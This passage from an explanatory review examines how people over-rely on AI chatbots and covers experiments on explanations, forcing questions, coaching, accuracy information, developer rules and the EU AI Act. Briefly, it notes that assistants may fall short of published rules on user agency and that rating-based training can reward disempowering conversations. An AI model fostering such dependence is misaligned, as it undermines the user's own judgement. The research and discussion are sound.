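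The benefit of starting alone before using a chatbot seems to depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying quality and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use GPT-4o during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents.

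| Time for the task | AI early | AI throughout | AI late | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People in a hurry did significantly better with early access to the chatbot than with late access. With 30 minutes, those who started without it scored about a point higher than those who had it from the start, but none of the differences between individual groups was significant. The evidence on memory is a little stronger. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without it.

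Given 30 minutes, people with late access to the AI produced about as many arguments as people with no AI, but their essays were less one-sided. Some had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot gave them points in favour of it. Zhi and colleagues found no cases in testing where the chatbot misrepresented the documents, so their experiment is about how AI affects people's reasoning, not whether people catch its mistakes.

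### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

The 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review offer little support for the idea that explanations reduce automation bias by helping people reject an AI's bad reasons. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, which highlight the areas that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right, but tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists seem to have focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image.

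Changing the length of an explanation does not solve the problem. Romeo and Conti cite a study of psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, in which very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. In another study, on choosing job candidates, complex explanations were hard to process. People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and so accept its answer without considering the reasons.

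Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people in total solved mazes with an AI's help. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, a tenant who asks about a notice period could check a reply in seconds if it quoted the relevant clause and its page number. A reply that explained how notice periods usually work might sound just as convincing, but the tenant would still have to search the whole lease to check it.

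People also check more when they expect errors. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, participants who knew that the AI could be wrong examined its recommendations more thoroughly. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions, though people who check carefully may also be better at choosing candidates. In their review, Romeo and Conti conclude that getting users to engage with an answer is more promising than explaining it to them, but most of the studies they covered tested older, specialised systems rather than chatbots.

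*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contradicted themselves. It suggests software that detects and highlights such contradictions, but this would not help with a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent. Software can also highlight words with high model uncertainty, but *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that this marks uncertainty about individual pieces of text, not about whether the claim is true, and users may not know the difference.

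### Questions about an AI's plan

Another approach is to ask people about an AI's work before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

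One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback on the plan and draft, which showed whether they had noticed the error.

People who had answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who had answered the "what if" question missed the most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Some people also dropped out, leaving 45 in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group. If less patient participants were more likely to give up on the extra question, the assumptions group would look more careful than it should.

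In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the control group. But the order of all four groups is the exact reverse of their order in the simple averages, and the contrast between tasks with and without errors is also reversed, so the outcome may have been coded backwards in this analysis. If so, the question about assumptions did help, and participants' preferences are a poor guide to which question to use, because they thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion.

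### Assistants that coach or answer

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an MIT Media Lab study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), all participants used the same chatbot, based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade people of the correct answer. The study has become a popular argument for chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers, although it did not compare the two. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents it as evidence that an AI can act "as a coach, versus as a crutch".

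Participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each, they first judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot for up to nine rounds each and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help. The researchers analysed data from the 67 of 105 recruits who completed all three sessions and passed attention checks.

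Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while people had the chatbot. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this decline came from fake items that people mistook for real ones.

The decline is measured from the unaided test at the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot, and not from before the study started, as MIT News describes it. The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better measure of what they had retained. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop at the end of sessions partly reflects tiredness or a brief dependence on the chatbot. The study had no group that worked without AI for the whole month, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused either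 decline.

The advice about coaching comes from a later analysis of the conversations. A language model labelled each one for 21 strategies, and the researchers correlated these strategies with people's ability to spot fake items. Guiding questions were associated with better unaided judgments after the chat (a correlation of 0.29) and slightly worse judgments during it. Asking people about their confidence was associated with worse judgments afterwards (−0.42).

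This is weak evidence that guiding questions teach people. The chatbot used them in 40 of the 48 cases analysed, leaving only eight for comparison. The study also tested so many strategies that a few correlations as strong as 0.29 would probably appear by chance. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before they talked to the chatbot. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning from one session to the next, but the chatbot may have asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at the task. The fraction experiments had a similar problem, because people chose whether to ask for hints or answers.

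The study also sorted participants into types based on their comments, and classed 21% as "Dependency Developers", who had become more passive. The categories are not very clear, because one participant's remarks, including that they were "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts, appear as an example both of this type and of people who had grown more sceptical of the AI.

Coaching may still work. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks guiding questions or one that gives answers, then test both groups without help some weeks later. To study delegation, they would also have to let people choose whether to use a chatbot for part of that later test.

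### Choosing whether to use AI next time

None of these experiments on forcing, questions and coaching measured whether people chose AI less often for a later task. Buçinca and colleagues came closest by asking about using the system frequently, and the answers differed little. Any claim that these designs reduce later delegation is therefore an inference. People who catch more errors may ask AI less often, but people who feel able to catch errors may also feel safer asking again.

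The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would later choose to use an algorithm. People who had seen it make errors were less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were, so an intervention that reduces delegation can also make decisions worse. Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to use it.

Correcting people's beliefs about time savings would address the choice to use AI more directly. Yu and colleagues recommend changing beliefs, partly because people who did two tasks alone were no less likely than the control group to use the chatbot. That result suggests that a little practice at working alone is not enough, but not that correcting beliefs would work better, which they did not test. An assistant could tell users that people finish a certain kind of task faster by themselves. This should reduce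 use for such tasks if people return to the assistant for speed, but it may change little if they return because it saves effort or is already open. The message would also need regular updating as assistants became quicker to use.

Showing an assistant's accuracy for each kind of task is a similar idea, also with only indirect evidence. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the odds of delegating were about 1.2 times as high for each 10 percentage points of accuracy people believed the AI had. If the link is causal, correcting someone who thinks an AI is 60% accurate when the true figure is 30% would lower a 50% chance of delegating to about 37%. That would be worthwhile, but many people would still delegate to an AI that is usually wrong.

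Information about accuracy may also have less effect than this calculation suggests. In the experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended the answer "over 21" or "under 21", and some participants received information about how accurate it was. Its "over 21" recommendations were right 73.3% of the time. Participants with the information estimated this rate more accurately, at 70.9% on average, compared with 65.1% for those without it. But the two groups revised their own answers in much the same way after seeing a recommendation. The experiment did not test the information's effect on whether people chose to consult the AI.

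The developer of a consumer assistant would also have to decide what counts as one kind of task. An average accuracy for legal questions would be misleading if the assistant explained common terms well but got recent local rules wrong. Users would need the figure for questions like theirs, which the developer may not have.

### Developers' rules and the EU AI Act

Some of the rules AI developers publish for their models concern users' dependence on them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own. A section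 added in October 2025 says the assistant should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's rule is more directly relevant to ordinary follow-on decisions, because it covers practical as well as emotional reliance. It is also hard to apply. If someone gets help with an email and then immediately asks whether to take a job, the model usually cannot tell without asking whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. OpenAI's section on real-world ties would apply more clearly to someone who had stopped discussing such choices with friends.

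A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether assistants encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user, among other things. Support for users' agency was only low to moderate in the models of the time, and it varied widely between developers. The tests score replies to simulated users, so they cannot show whether real people kept decisions for themselves. A developer could also undermine its own rules by training a model to earn good user ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations.

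Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose, so it would normally cover a tool that ranks job applicants for an employer. Article 14 would not normally protect an applicant who asks a general chatbot whether to accept the job, even if a lot depends on the answer.

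Even where Article 14 applies, people who are aware of a bias may not resist it. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias when people and AI make decisions together. The study of job candidates suggests that warnings about possible errors can increase checking. But in Vicente and Matute's experiments, most participants noticed the AI's errors and many still went on to repeat them.

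### Is friction paternalistic?

Making people wait, answer first or justify themselves takes extra time or effort even when the assistant is right. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such requirements raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong. With an assistant that is wrong 3% of the time, the same effect would add about 0.6 right answers per 100 questions. If each question required a 30-second wait, the user would wait 50 minutes for that gain, and might also reject some good answers. That is clearly not worthwhile for someone looking up film times. Zhi and colleagues also found that people with only ten minutes wrote much worse essays when they had to wait for the chatbot.

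Another objection to friction, this one of principle, is that adults are entitled to decide which skills they want to keep and which decisions they care about. A person who has chosen to leave meal planning to an assistant does not need it to ask what they would have cooked. Friction that ignores such choices would take a decision away from the user, even though it is meant to protect their independence.

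Friction doesn't have to be the same for every question, though. An assistant could correct an email immediately but ask which way a person is leaning before advising them on a job offer. When a wrong choice would have serious consequences, a 30-second pause is worth taking even if it seldom prevents one. Users could also set the rule themselves, for example by telling the assistant to ask for their view first on money and health but never on recipes.

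Both adjustments can go wrong. An assistant could mistake a question about taking two medicines together for a request for a simple fact and miss how much is at stake. People can also abandon their stated wishes in the moment, as they often did in Yan's experiment with a simulated agent. Most people may never set a rule, in which case the developer's default determines how much friction they get, as it does with permissions for coding agents.

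Someone who wants the assistant to hold back on important decisions may therefore need a setting that is harder to switch off on impulse, such as one that takes a day to change. This would restrict them only in a way they had chosen, but it would still be a nuisance when they had a good reason to want a quick answer.
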